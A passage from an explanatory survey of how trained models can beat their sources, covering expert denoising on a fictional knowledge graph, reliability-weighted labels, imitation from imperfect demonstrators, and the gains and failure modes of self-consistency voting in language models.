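Temperature matters here because the researchers scored the model by the probability it gave to the right class. Where the labellers disagree, the model might give the right class a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, but almost 1 at a low temperature.

The simulation can't separate the effect of diversity from that of lower accuracy, because increasing σ makes the labellers disagree more and makes each one less accurate. A cleaner test would keep their accuracy fixed and vary only how often their mistakes coincide.

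### A fictional encyclopedia

Abreu and colleagues applied the idea to language models and distinguished three ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, everyone writes about the same things, and a vote removes their individual mistakes. In skill selection, the people who know a topic write more about it, so the model follows them. In skill generalization, the model combines facts from different people to answer a question none of them could answer.

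To test these, they built a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two entities by a relation. It has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The structure comes from real data, but another language model invented all the names, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand.

Each simulated expert has its own copy of the graph. In the denoising experiment, every fact in the copy is correct with a fixed probability, called the coverage. Otherwise the program replaces one of the two entities with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The expert then writes paragraphs about randomly chosen entities and states false beliefs as confidently as true ones. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete each true fact.

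With 100 experts who each had 20 per cent of the facts right, the model completed more than 80 per cent correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent, as expected from Proposition 1.

The number of experts matters more than the amount of text, because an expert with a false belief repeats it every time. If coverage is 20 per cent, wrong answers never coincide and ties are broken at random, an exact vote would be right on 34 per cent of facts with five experts, 65 per cent with ten, 93 per cent with 20, and almost all with 100. The real model may do worse because some types contain few entities, which makes wrong answers coincide, or because it does not reproduce the experts' proportions exactly.

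This is the clearest demonstration of denoising in a language model, but the conditions are ideal. The ten million paragraphs cover 25,000 entities, which gives about 400 paragraphs per entity, or four from each of 100 experts. Every expert covers every topic, and the program draws their mistakes independently. Because real people's mistakes often coincide, Abreu and colleagues next studied selection.

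### Experts who write about what they know

Proposition 1's limit on plain sampling need not hold if people write most about what they know best, as lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. The training text then already contains more from the better source on each topic, so a model can outperform each of its sources even at temperature 1.

Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for this with two experts. Let *r*₁(*x*) and *r*₂(*x*) be their average rewards on question *x*, and let *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) be the shares of the training text on *x* that each one wrote, which add up to 1. A model that reproduces the text's proportions earns *g*₁*r*₁ + *g*₂*r*₂ on that question. Subtracting *r*₁ gives the model's lead over expert 1, and subtracting *r*₂ gives its lead over expert 2:

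- lead over expert 1: *g*₂(*r*₂ − *r*₁)
- lead over expert 2: *g*₁(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

To transcend, the model needs both leads to be positive when averaged over the test questions. Their sum must then be positive too, which gives Theorem 2.1:

average of (*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*g*₁ − *g*₂) > 0.

The condition requires that each expert tends to write more than the other on the questions where that expert is better. If both write the same amount about every question, *g*₁ − *g*₂ is always zero and the condition fails.

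Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. A test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question.

| | Law | Cryptography | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cryptographer | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1, if both write equally about both fields | 60% | 60% | 60% |
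| Model at temperature 1, if each writes 80% of the text in their own field | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive when one of its terms is negative. Suppose the lawyer gets all legal questions and 80 per cent of cryptography questions right, while the cryptographer gets no legal questions and 90 per cent of cryptography questions right. The lawyer writes 90 per cent of the legal text and half of the cryptography text. The average in the theorem is 0.4, so the condition holds. But the model scores 90 per cent on law and 85 per cent on cryptography. Its average of 87.5 per cent is far above the cryptographer's 45 per cent but below the lawyer's 90 per cent.

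Selection can also counteract a shared misconception, because a model learns from texts rather than people. If nine laypeople hold the same false belief about a law and one lawyer knows better, the laypeople win a vote nine to one. But if each layperson writes one text on the subject and the lawyer writes 20, the correct answer appears in 20 of the 29 texts, and a model that decodes greedily gives that answer.

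#### Varying the specialization

For their experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 clusters of related facts, about 11 facts each. Each expert has a different accuracy *s* in each cluster. When writing about an entity, the expert includes a fact with probability

α*s* + (1 − α).

The setting α controls how closely the experts stick to what they know. At α = 1, an expert with no knowledge of a cluster never writes about it. At α = 0.8, the same expert includes a fifth of the facts that come up and gets them all wrong, while an expert who knows the cluster perfectly includes every fact that comes up.

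The researchers tested values of α from 0.8 to 1 with experts who knew either 1 or 10 per cent of the graph. Accuracy rose with α and with the number of experts. At both levels of knowledge, the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts.

One reason for needing many experts is that each fact must be known to at least one of them. If each expert knows a random 1 per cent of the facts, 100 experts together know about 63 per cent and 500 know about 99 per cent. If each knows a random 10 per cent, 50 experts together know more than 99 per cent.

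However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of selection. The model apparently used greedy decoding, so majority voting could also have corrected scattered mistakes. The program also still replaced facts at random for each expert instead of giving many experts the same misconception. A direct test of the claim about temperature 1 would sample at that temperature and compare the result with the best expert. Giving the non-experts a common false belief would test whether selection overcomes shared mistakes.

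### Facts that no single expert can combine

Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither expert can answer the question "Who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died?" This is called a two-hop question because answering it requires using one fact and then the other.

Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, on the experts' single facts. To teach it the form of the question, they added 80,000 two-hop facts, each of which a single expert could have worked out. The test used only questions whose two facts belonged to different experts. The model was nearly perfect on single facts but answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer for the second relation would score 20 per cent. Varying the wording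 of the single facts raised the score to 37 per cent.

Denoising cannot explain this improvement. The experts in this experiment made no mistakes to remove, and none of them could give the correct answer, so it would get no votes. If the model does better than guessing, it must have learned something about how facts connect.

Abreu and colleagues explain why training might encourage this. A model that memorizes two-hop answers has to store each one separately, while a model that looks up two facts in succession needs to store only the single facts, plus some fixed overhead for combining them. A learner biased toward simpler solutions will combine facts once the number of two-hop examples exceeds the number of single facts plus that overhead. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts, so an ideal learner of this kind would combine them unless the overhead was very high.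 The real model combined them only some of the time.

The model did much better, with accuracy above 60 per cent, when it could write out the intermediate step and name Galadron Abyss before giving the final answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns generalization into selection, because each step is a question that some expert can answer.

### Estimating who is reliable

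In all these experiments, the model learns from a pool of answers that don't include the names of the people who gave them. If the data include names, a method can estimate each person's reliability and give more weight to the more reliable people. The earlier rule for weighting radiologists needed a record of how often each had been right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without such a record, for example when several doctors have assessed the same patients and nobody knows the true condition.

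The method starts with provisional answers, often from a majority vote, and estimates each person's error rates by comparing their answers with these. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Dawid and Skene found this procedure "slow but sure". If one doctor agrees with the provisional answers 90 per cent of the time and two others agree 60 per cent of the time, the next round gives the first doctor's answers more weight.

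*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes models like this as a milestone because they replaced simple majority voting. They need more data than majority voting, since the full version estimates how often each person gives each answer for each true class, which takes thousands of numbers with 100 people and ten classes.

Weighting can also make results worse. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the weighting method with majority voting in two simulations. In the first, most workers answer at random, and the method identifies the few experts and does much better than majority voting. In the second, there are two types of question and some workers are good at only one. The method gives those workers most of the weight and gets the other type wrong, because a single weight per worker cannot represent skill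 that varies by type of question.

Guan and colleagues tested weighting on 126,522 images of the retina that real doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4 per cent of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7 per cent of the time, so some mistakes were inconsistent even within one person. A network that learned the doctors' average opinion had an error rate of 23.83 per cent. Predicting each doctor separately and averaging the predictions lowered it to 21.86 per cent, and learning a weight for each doctor lowered it to 20.58 per cent. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help.

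#### From labels to behaviour

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to imitation learning. The method assumes that a demonstrator with expertise ρ acts optimally with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random, where ρ can depend on the situation. It estimates one optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) and the expertise levels that together best explain all the demonstrators' behaviour. Because the expertise levels account for the random actions, the estimated policy leaves them out without relying on a low temperature.

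In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators had to complete three small tasks: unlocking a door, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, and walking to a goal. Each demonstrator had mastered one task and acted optimally on the other two only with probability β.

| β | Average demonstrator's reward | Best demonstrator's reward | Learned policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
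| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The learned policy beat the best demonstrator by a wide margin when each demonstrator did very poorly outside their own task. At β = 0.5 and above, it did worse than the best demonstrator because there was less to gain and the policy was itself imperfect.

Beliaev and colleagues also divided Lichess players into five groups by rating and applied the method to their king-and-pawn endgames, without giving it the ratings. The method ranked the groups in the right order, but its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933, and the top two groups were almost tied.

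Majority voting assumes that mistakes are random, so it can fail when many demonstrators make the same ones. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated six demonstrators controlling virtual robots. All six mixed actions from the same good controller and the same poor one, each in its own proportion. In the harder test, only about a tenth of the actions came from the good controller, so a vote would have favoured the poor one.

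The method trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If one demonstrator uses the good controller more than the others, actions that look typical of that demonstrator are more likely to be good. With a four-legged robot, the method achieved a reward of 5,932 in the harder test, compared with 1,473 for plain behavioural cloning and 1,377 for the method of Beliaev and colleagues.

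But the robot also practised in the simulator, using the estimated quality of each action as its reward, so this was not imitation alone. The method can also tell the two controllers apart but mistake the poor one for the good one, because nothing in the demonstrations shows which is better. Pan and colleagues therefore had an expert check the labels of five actions, and found that checking one worked about as well.

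## Voting over a language model's sampled answers

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed self-consistency, which takes a vote among answers sampled from a single model. It needs no further training, no second model and no labels showing which answers are right.

### The procedure

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers. Wang and colleagues did this by placing a few worked examples in front of the question.
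2. Sample *N* responses independently at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning. In arithmetic problems, this is the number after the words "The answer is".
4. Return the most frequent answer.

In one problem used by Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains of reasoning reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones, even when their steps differ.

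The answer that wins the vote can differ from the one the most probable chain reaches. Suppose a model has eight possible chains for a problem. One has a probability of 0.3 and ends at 12. Five have a probability of 0.1 each and end at 15, so 15 has a total probability of 0.5. The other two, also at 0.1 each, end at 9 and 20.

| Final answer | Chains that reach it | Total probability | After squaring each chain's probability and rescaling |
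|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | one at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 15 | five at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 9 | one at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 20 | one at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Greedy decoding gives 12 if it finds the most probable chain, while a vote over enough samples gives 15. The last column shows that sharpening whole texts, as in the power distribution, moves probability towards 12. Self-consistency adds up the probabilities of all chains with the same answer before favouring the largest total.

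Voting helps only if the samples differ. At temperature zero, all *N* chains would be identical, and the vote would return the greedy answer. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the model. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Two essays are almost never identical, so voting on essays would require another way to test whether they agree.

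### The voters are samples, not people

All the votes come from the same model, and only the random draws differ. For a given model and question, one sample's answer has no effect on the next, so the votes are independent in a way that people's votes rarely are.

List and Goodin's result for plurality votes therefore applies exactly to each question, provided that the right answer is the model's most probable one.

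Whether the vote removes human errors depends on how much of people's disagreement the model still reflects. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people behind the training data would answer a question correctly and 40 per cent would make the same mistake. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, a vote among its samples gives the same result as a vote among the people. But if later training has raised the probability of the mistake to 90 per cent, the vote will pick the mistake, even though most of the people would answer correctly.

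### The first results

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four families of language models, using examples in the prompt and no training for the task. They sampled 40 responses to each question and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
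| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |

The gains were usually smaller on commonsense questions. PaLM-540B's accuracy rose from 79.0 to 80.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA and from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent on StrategyQA. Voting also can't help a model that never finds the right answer. UL2-20B scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, both with and without voting.

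Other methods worked less well than self-consistency. With code-davinci-001, picking the sampled chain with the highest probability improved accuracy much less than voting over the same number of samples. With LaMDA-137B, the researchers put the worked examples in 40 different orders and took a vote among the greedy answers, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1 to only 19.2 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for self-consistency.

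Searching more widely for a probable chain of reasoning could lower accuracy. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B answered 23.6 per cent correctly when the search kept one partial text and 16.1 per cent when it kept ten. With a vote over ten sampled chains, the model answered 25.3 per cent correctly.

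### How fast the vote settles

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable final answer. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) derives bounds on how likely the vote is to match this answer after a finite number of samples. The speed of convergence depends mainly on how much more probable this answer is than the second most probable one.

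*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a simple bound of this kind. If the model has *m* possible answers and the mode leads the runner-up by γ, then a vote over *N* samples returns the mode with a probability of at least

1 − (*m* − 1) e^(−*N*γ²/2).

To prove this, we compare the mode with one rival at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least γ, and the rival ties or beats the mode only if the total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a sum of independent draws is to stray far from its expected value, and here it gives a probability of at most e^(−*N*γ²/2). There are *m* − 1 rivals, so the probability that any of them ties or beats the mode is at most (*m* − 1)e^(−*N*γ²/2).

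The example with eight chains has four different answers, and answer 15 leads answer 12 by 0.2. The bound guarantees a probability of about 0.945 that 15 wins the vote with 200 samples, but the true probability is above 0.99 with far fewer samples.

| Samples | Probability that the vote returns 15, with ties broken at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 40 | about 0.92 |
| 100 | about 0.99 |

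Because the bound contains the square of the lead, a lead of 0.02 would need about 100 times as many samples as a lead of 0.2. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a sharper estimate, in which how fast the vote settles depends on the squared lead divided by the combined probability of the two leading answers. For the same lead of 0.1, the vote settles about seven times faster if the mode has probability 0.12 and the runner-up 0.02 than if they have 0.55 and 0.45.

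A program can also track the leading answer's margin as samples arrive and stop early. The project page for *Certified Self-Consistency* describes a stopping rule that remains valid whenever sampling ends, so a question with a wide lead needs few samples. The rule certifies only that the answer is the model's mode. *CITE*, which presents another method of this kind, calls that guarantee "distinct from answer correctness". When the mode is wrong, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

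### Why voting levels off

Once the vote picks the model's most probable answer to nearly every question, more samples hardly change its accuracy. Accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples usually gave most of the benefit.

The chance that at least one sample is right, often called coverage, keeps growing with more samples for much longer than the vote's accuracy does. If each sample is right with probability *p*, the coverage of *N* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.05 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. The right answer appears at least once among 16 samples with probability 0.56, and among 100 samples with probability 0.994, but it almost never wins the vote. Brown and colleagues pointed out this gap between coverage and voting in 2024.

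The gap persists in newer models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Across the three, a vote over 16 responses was right 78.4 per cent of the time, while at least one response was right 87.7 per cent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses in 43 per cent of cases, so even a perfect method for choosing among them could have corrected only that share of the wrong votes.

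*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains from voting level off early in modern models, and that accuracy in some configurations falls at high sample counts. The paper suggests that extra samples introduce noise on problems the model had already solved. A mixture of easy and hard questions is a more plausible explanation, because when the right answer is the model's most likely answer, extra samples make it more likely to win the vote.

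Suppose each question has two options, and the model answers correctly with probability 0.8 on the easy half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half.

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 101 | over 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

As more answers are sampled, accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly because the right answer has a wide lead, while accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly because the wrong answer has a narrow lead. Average accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls.

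### Gains in reasoning models

Newer models gain less from voting because they make fewer mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much voting over eight samples improved on a single sample in four reasoning and four non-reasoning setups. On MATH-500, the reasoning models were right 94.8 to 96.4 per cent of the time with one sample, and voting added 1.1 points on average. The non-reasoning models started at 84.4 to 90.2 per cent and gained 3.5 points.

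Voting removed about the same share of errors, 25 per cent, from models with and without reasoning. The gain was three times larger without reasoning because those models made far more errors to begin with. On the other four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects, voting removed 16.3 per cent of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1 per cent of the other models' errors.

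Two opposite effects produce these figures. Althoubi studied them with Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. He tested the versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters both ways, so within each comparison the training was the same and the only difference was whether the model reasoned first.

The first effect is that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often, which makes them harder to outvote. Althoubi measured this with the probability that two different wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, this probability is

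Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), added up over the wrong answers.

If three wrong samples give 18 and the other two give 20, the result is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. The average was higher with reasoning switched on for both versions on all five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

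Reasoning also changes which problems the model gets wrong, and the problems it still gets wrong might be ones that lead to more similar mistakes. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. In the other nine, the model's wrong answers still matched each other more often when it used reasoning.

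Reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the pattern of errors matters, because the right answer wins whenever more than half of the samples are right. Averaged over the benchmarks and the two versions, fewer than half of the samples were right on 36.9 per cent of problems without reasoning and on 13.6 per cent with it. On each of these remaining problems, though, the errors were more concentrated with reasoning, which made it harder for the right answer to win.

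Althoubi also checked whether this concentration directly harms voting. When only a minority of samples were right, voting gave the right answer 9.8 per cent of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4 per cent for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were few such problems, and he treats the result only as supporting evidence.

### Problems that voting makes worse

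Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer many individual questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026) measured this in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question and counted a question as harmed if a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. For Qwen, voting harmed 56.6 per cent of the questions, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent. For Llama, it harmed 65.7 per cent, and average accuracy rose from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent.

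Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions, because the losses on those questions are usually smaller than the gains on the others. Suppose there are ten questions. On six of them, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and a particular wrong answer with a higher probability. On the other four, it gives the right answer with probability 0.55. A single sample is right 34 per cent of the time on average. A vote over many samples gets the six questions wrong and the four right, so average accuracy rises to 40 per cent even though it falls on 60 per cent of the questions.

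In this count, a question on which accuracy falls from 2 per cent to zero counts as much as Qwen's worst case, a loss of 47 points. The 56.6 per cent figure therefore measures how often voting lowered accuracy, not by how much.

Bahuguna explored the effect on 47 questions, then registered his predictions before analysing the other 151. He predicted that voting would harm at least a third of those 151, and it harmed 60.3 per cent of them for Qwen and 65.6 per cent for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on them was 31.8 per cent with or without voting.

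Agreement among the samples was not a reliable guide to which votes to trust. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's winning answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time and Llama's only 28.6 per cent, lower than in Llama's group with the least agreement. Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy on GSM8K, so low agreement may be a useful warning of a wrong answer on questions within the model's ability, but not on questions that are far too hard for it.

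Bahuguna also tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most frequent answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes the full vote. It used about a third fewer samples than always voting but was no more accurate. A rule based on the model's uncertainty about each token did no better.

#### Very small models

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied even smaller models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with votes over only five samples. They also tested compressed versions that store each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Their measure of harm is stricter than Bahuguna's because it counts only questions that greedy decoding answered correctly and the vote answered wrongly. They used 200 questions from each of two benchmarks.

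| Model and benchmark | Samples | Questions harmed | Net change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond (Bahuguna) | 64 | 56.6% | +2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond (Bahuguna) | 64 | 65.7% | +4.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GSM8K (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 4.0% | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 10.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B in 4 bits, MATH-500 (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 7.0% | −3.0 |

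Across all eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark, voting corrected a wrong answer on 4 to 12.5 per cent of questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5 per cent. It lowered accuracy in only one combination, shown in the last row, where it corrected 4 per cent of the answers and made 7 per cent wrong.

In 80 to 90 per cent of the harmful cases, the vote was very close, and the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In the example with eight chains, a vote over five samples misses the most probable answer more than a third of the time, so some of the harm in these small models may be due to chance, which a larger vote would correct. A larger vote would not help where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test larger votes and ran each combination only once, so their figures don't separate the two causes.

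Their results suggest running greedy decoding first and voting only when the greedy answer shows signs of uncertainty. A simple rule based on these signs skipped 45 to 99 per cent of the votes and kept about 98 per cent of voting's accuracy, though the margins of error on the accuracy figure are wide.

### Overriding the vote

Ma and Zhang asked when additional answers should change the result of a vote. They took a vote over 16 answers, then collected eight more. They replaced the winner only if at least a set number of the eight agreed on a different answer.

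Additional answers from the same model reasoning again rarely changed the result. They usually confirmed the original winner, and when that winner was wrong, they seldom agreed on an alternative. We'd expect this, because drawing eight more samples from the same distribution repeats the first vote on a smaller scale.

Having the model write programs and then running them worked better. Requiring five of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.81 wrong answers per 100 cases and made 0.67 right ones wrong. Requiring six still corrected 2.59 and made no right answers wrong. Running a program prevents calculation errors but not mistakes in understanding the problem, and the programs helped on only a few questions.

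Adding answers from a more accurate model corrected more mistakes, up to 9.04 per 100 cases. But none of these combinations with the weaker model clearly beat a vote among the more accurate model's answers alone.

### Weighted and delegated votes

A plain vote counts every sample equally, although the model may be more confident in some than in others. When Wang and colleagues instead weighted each sample by the probability of its whole chain, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4 per cent to 59.9 per cent.

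This weighting counts probability twice, because sampling already draws probable chains more often. In the example with eight chains, the answer 12 gets an average weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 per sample, while 15 gets 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weighted vote therefore favours 12, as squaring the chains' probabilities does. Weighting chains by their average probability per token instead gave 74.1 per cent, about the same as a plain vote, because these averages hardly differed between chains.

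Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, response length and expressions of doubt. After correction for the number of tests, no comparison showed a significant improvement. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5 per cent of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 per cent of the time.

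Confidence can be more useful for weighting votes than for picking one response. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains that a weighted vote still lets scattered errors cancel, while picking the highest-scoring response is vulnerable to outliers. Sampling more responses produces more outliers, so this method can get worse with more samples.

Delegation is a more elaborate alternative to majority voting. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B for each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group gives part of its vote to its most frequent answer, and that part is larger the more its eight samples agree. It passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning, which divide what they receive in the same way until every vote has reached an answer.

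This method scored 42.2 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for a majority vote among the groups. When the two differed, delegation could favour a minority with consistent reasoning over a majority with inconsistent reasoning. The researchers found that the whole gain came from how much of its vote each group kept, not from which groups received the rest.

The majority vote in this comparison gave each group one vote, whether the group's answer had won by eight samples to none or by three to two, and it counted ties as wrong. A plain count of all 128 samples would have reflected these margins. Some of the 1.5 points may come from using the margins rather than from delegation.

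### How much human disagreement remains

Some evidence suggests that later training makes a model's reasoning less varied. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers narrows the range of reasoning steps a model will explore. However, they studied only correct chains of reasoning, so their result doesn't show whether wrong answers become less varied too. Althoubi's own comparison shows that having a model reason before it answers can also make its errors more alike, without any change in training.

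Neither study compared a model's answers with the range of answers people give. A model that always makes the same mistake may have copied it from people who all made it, or may have acquired it during later training. In both cases, a vote over the model's samples returns the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues looked for denoising in language models more directly, by lowering the temperature instead of taking a vote. They used SQuAD 2.0, which tests models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and several pretrained models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each answer on whether it matched the reference answer exactly, how much its words overlapped with the reference, and whether another language model judged the two to have the same meaning. Performance improved at lower temperatures, which they took as support for their chess findings.

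The test can't show that a model beat its sources, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would answer the SQuAD questions. In chess, the rating cap provides that baseline. A model that is much worse than those people at temperature 1 could also improve at a lower temperature, by making fewer random mistakes of its own.

Zhang and colleagues are cautious about extending their result to reasoning. Their theory assumes that the situations in the test also occur in training, and they note that an account of reasoning would have to drop this assumption. They also write that they have evidence that a low temperature removes errors, but none that it leads to new abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues built a fictional encyclopedia that provides the baseline SQuAD lacks.

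## What happens when the demonstrators share a mistake

Unlike the experts in the fictional encyclopedia, real people learn from the same schools, books and rumours, so they often make the same mistakes. When they do, we can't tell from their average accuracy alone whether a vote will help.

### Two crowds with the same average accuracy

Suppose two crowds answer questions with two options, and every member in both is right 60 per cent of the time overall. Members of the first crowd are right with probability 0.7 on 80 per cent of the questions and 0.2 on the rest. Members of the second are right with probability 0.9 on 40 per cent of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. On any one question, the members answer independently. The table compares both crowds with Condorcet's ideal crowd, whose members are right with probability 0.6 on every question.

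| Voters | Ideal crowd | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A very large majority vote is almost certain to get a question right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to get it wrong if each member is more likely to be wrong. A crowd can therefore waste much of its knowledge. On easier questions, the vote gains almost nothing if members are right 90 per cent of the time rather than 60 per cent. On harder questions, members may still be right 40 per cent of the time, but the vote almost never is.

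A model that imitated the second crowd perfectly would score 60 per cent at temperature 1 and only 40 per cent with greedy decoding. A small trial could miss the problem, because a vote among three members of this crowd is exactly as accurate as one member alone.

### How many votes a correlated crowd is worth

We can measure shared mistakes with a correlation, ρ. Give each voter a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then ρ is 0 if one voter's score gives no information about another's, and 1 if they are always right and wrong on the same questions. If each score has variance *v* and every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the average score of *n* voters has variance

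(*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For independent voters, the variance would be *v*/*n*. The average of the correlated group therefore varies as much as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. This quantity is the effective number of votes. If ρ is 0.1, 10 voters are worth 5.3 independent ones, 100 are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds 10.

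In the two crowds, the correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder than others. It equals the variance, across questions, of the members' probability of being right, divided by 0.6 × 0.4. This gives 0.17 for the first crowd, which is therefore never worth more than six independent votes, and 0.25 for the second, which is never worth more than four.

We can't tell from the effective number whether the majority will be right. A third crowd could have members who are each right with a probability of about 0.72 on 80 per cent of the questions and about 0.11 on the rest. Its average accuracy would be 60 per cent and its correlation 0.25, the same as in the second crowd. But with many voters, the majority would be right on 80 per cent of the questions in the third crowd and 40 per cent in the second.

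### Independence given the question

In 1992, Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes. He showed that a majority can still be more accurate than its average member if the average correlation is low enough.

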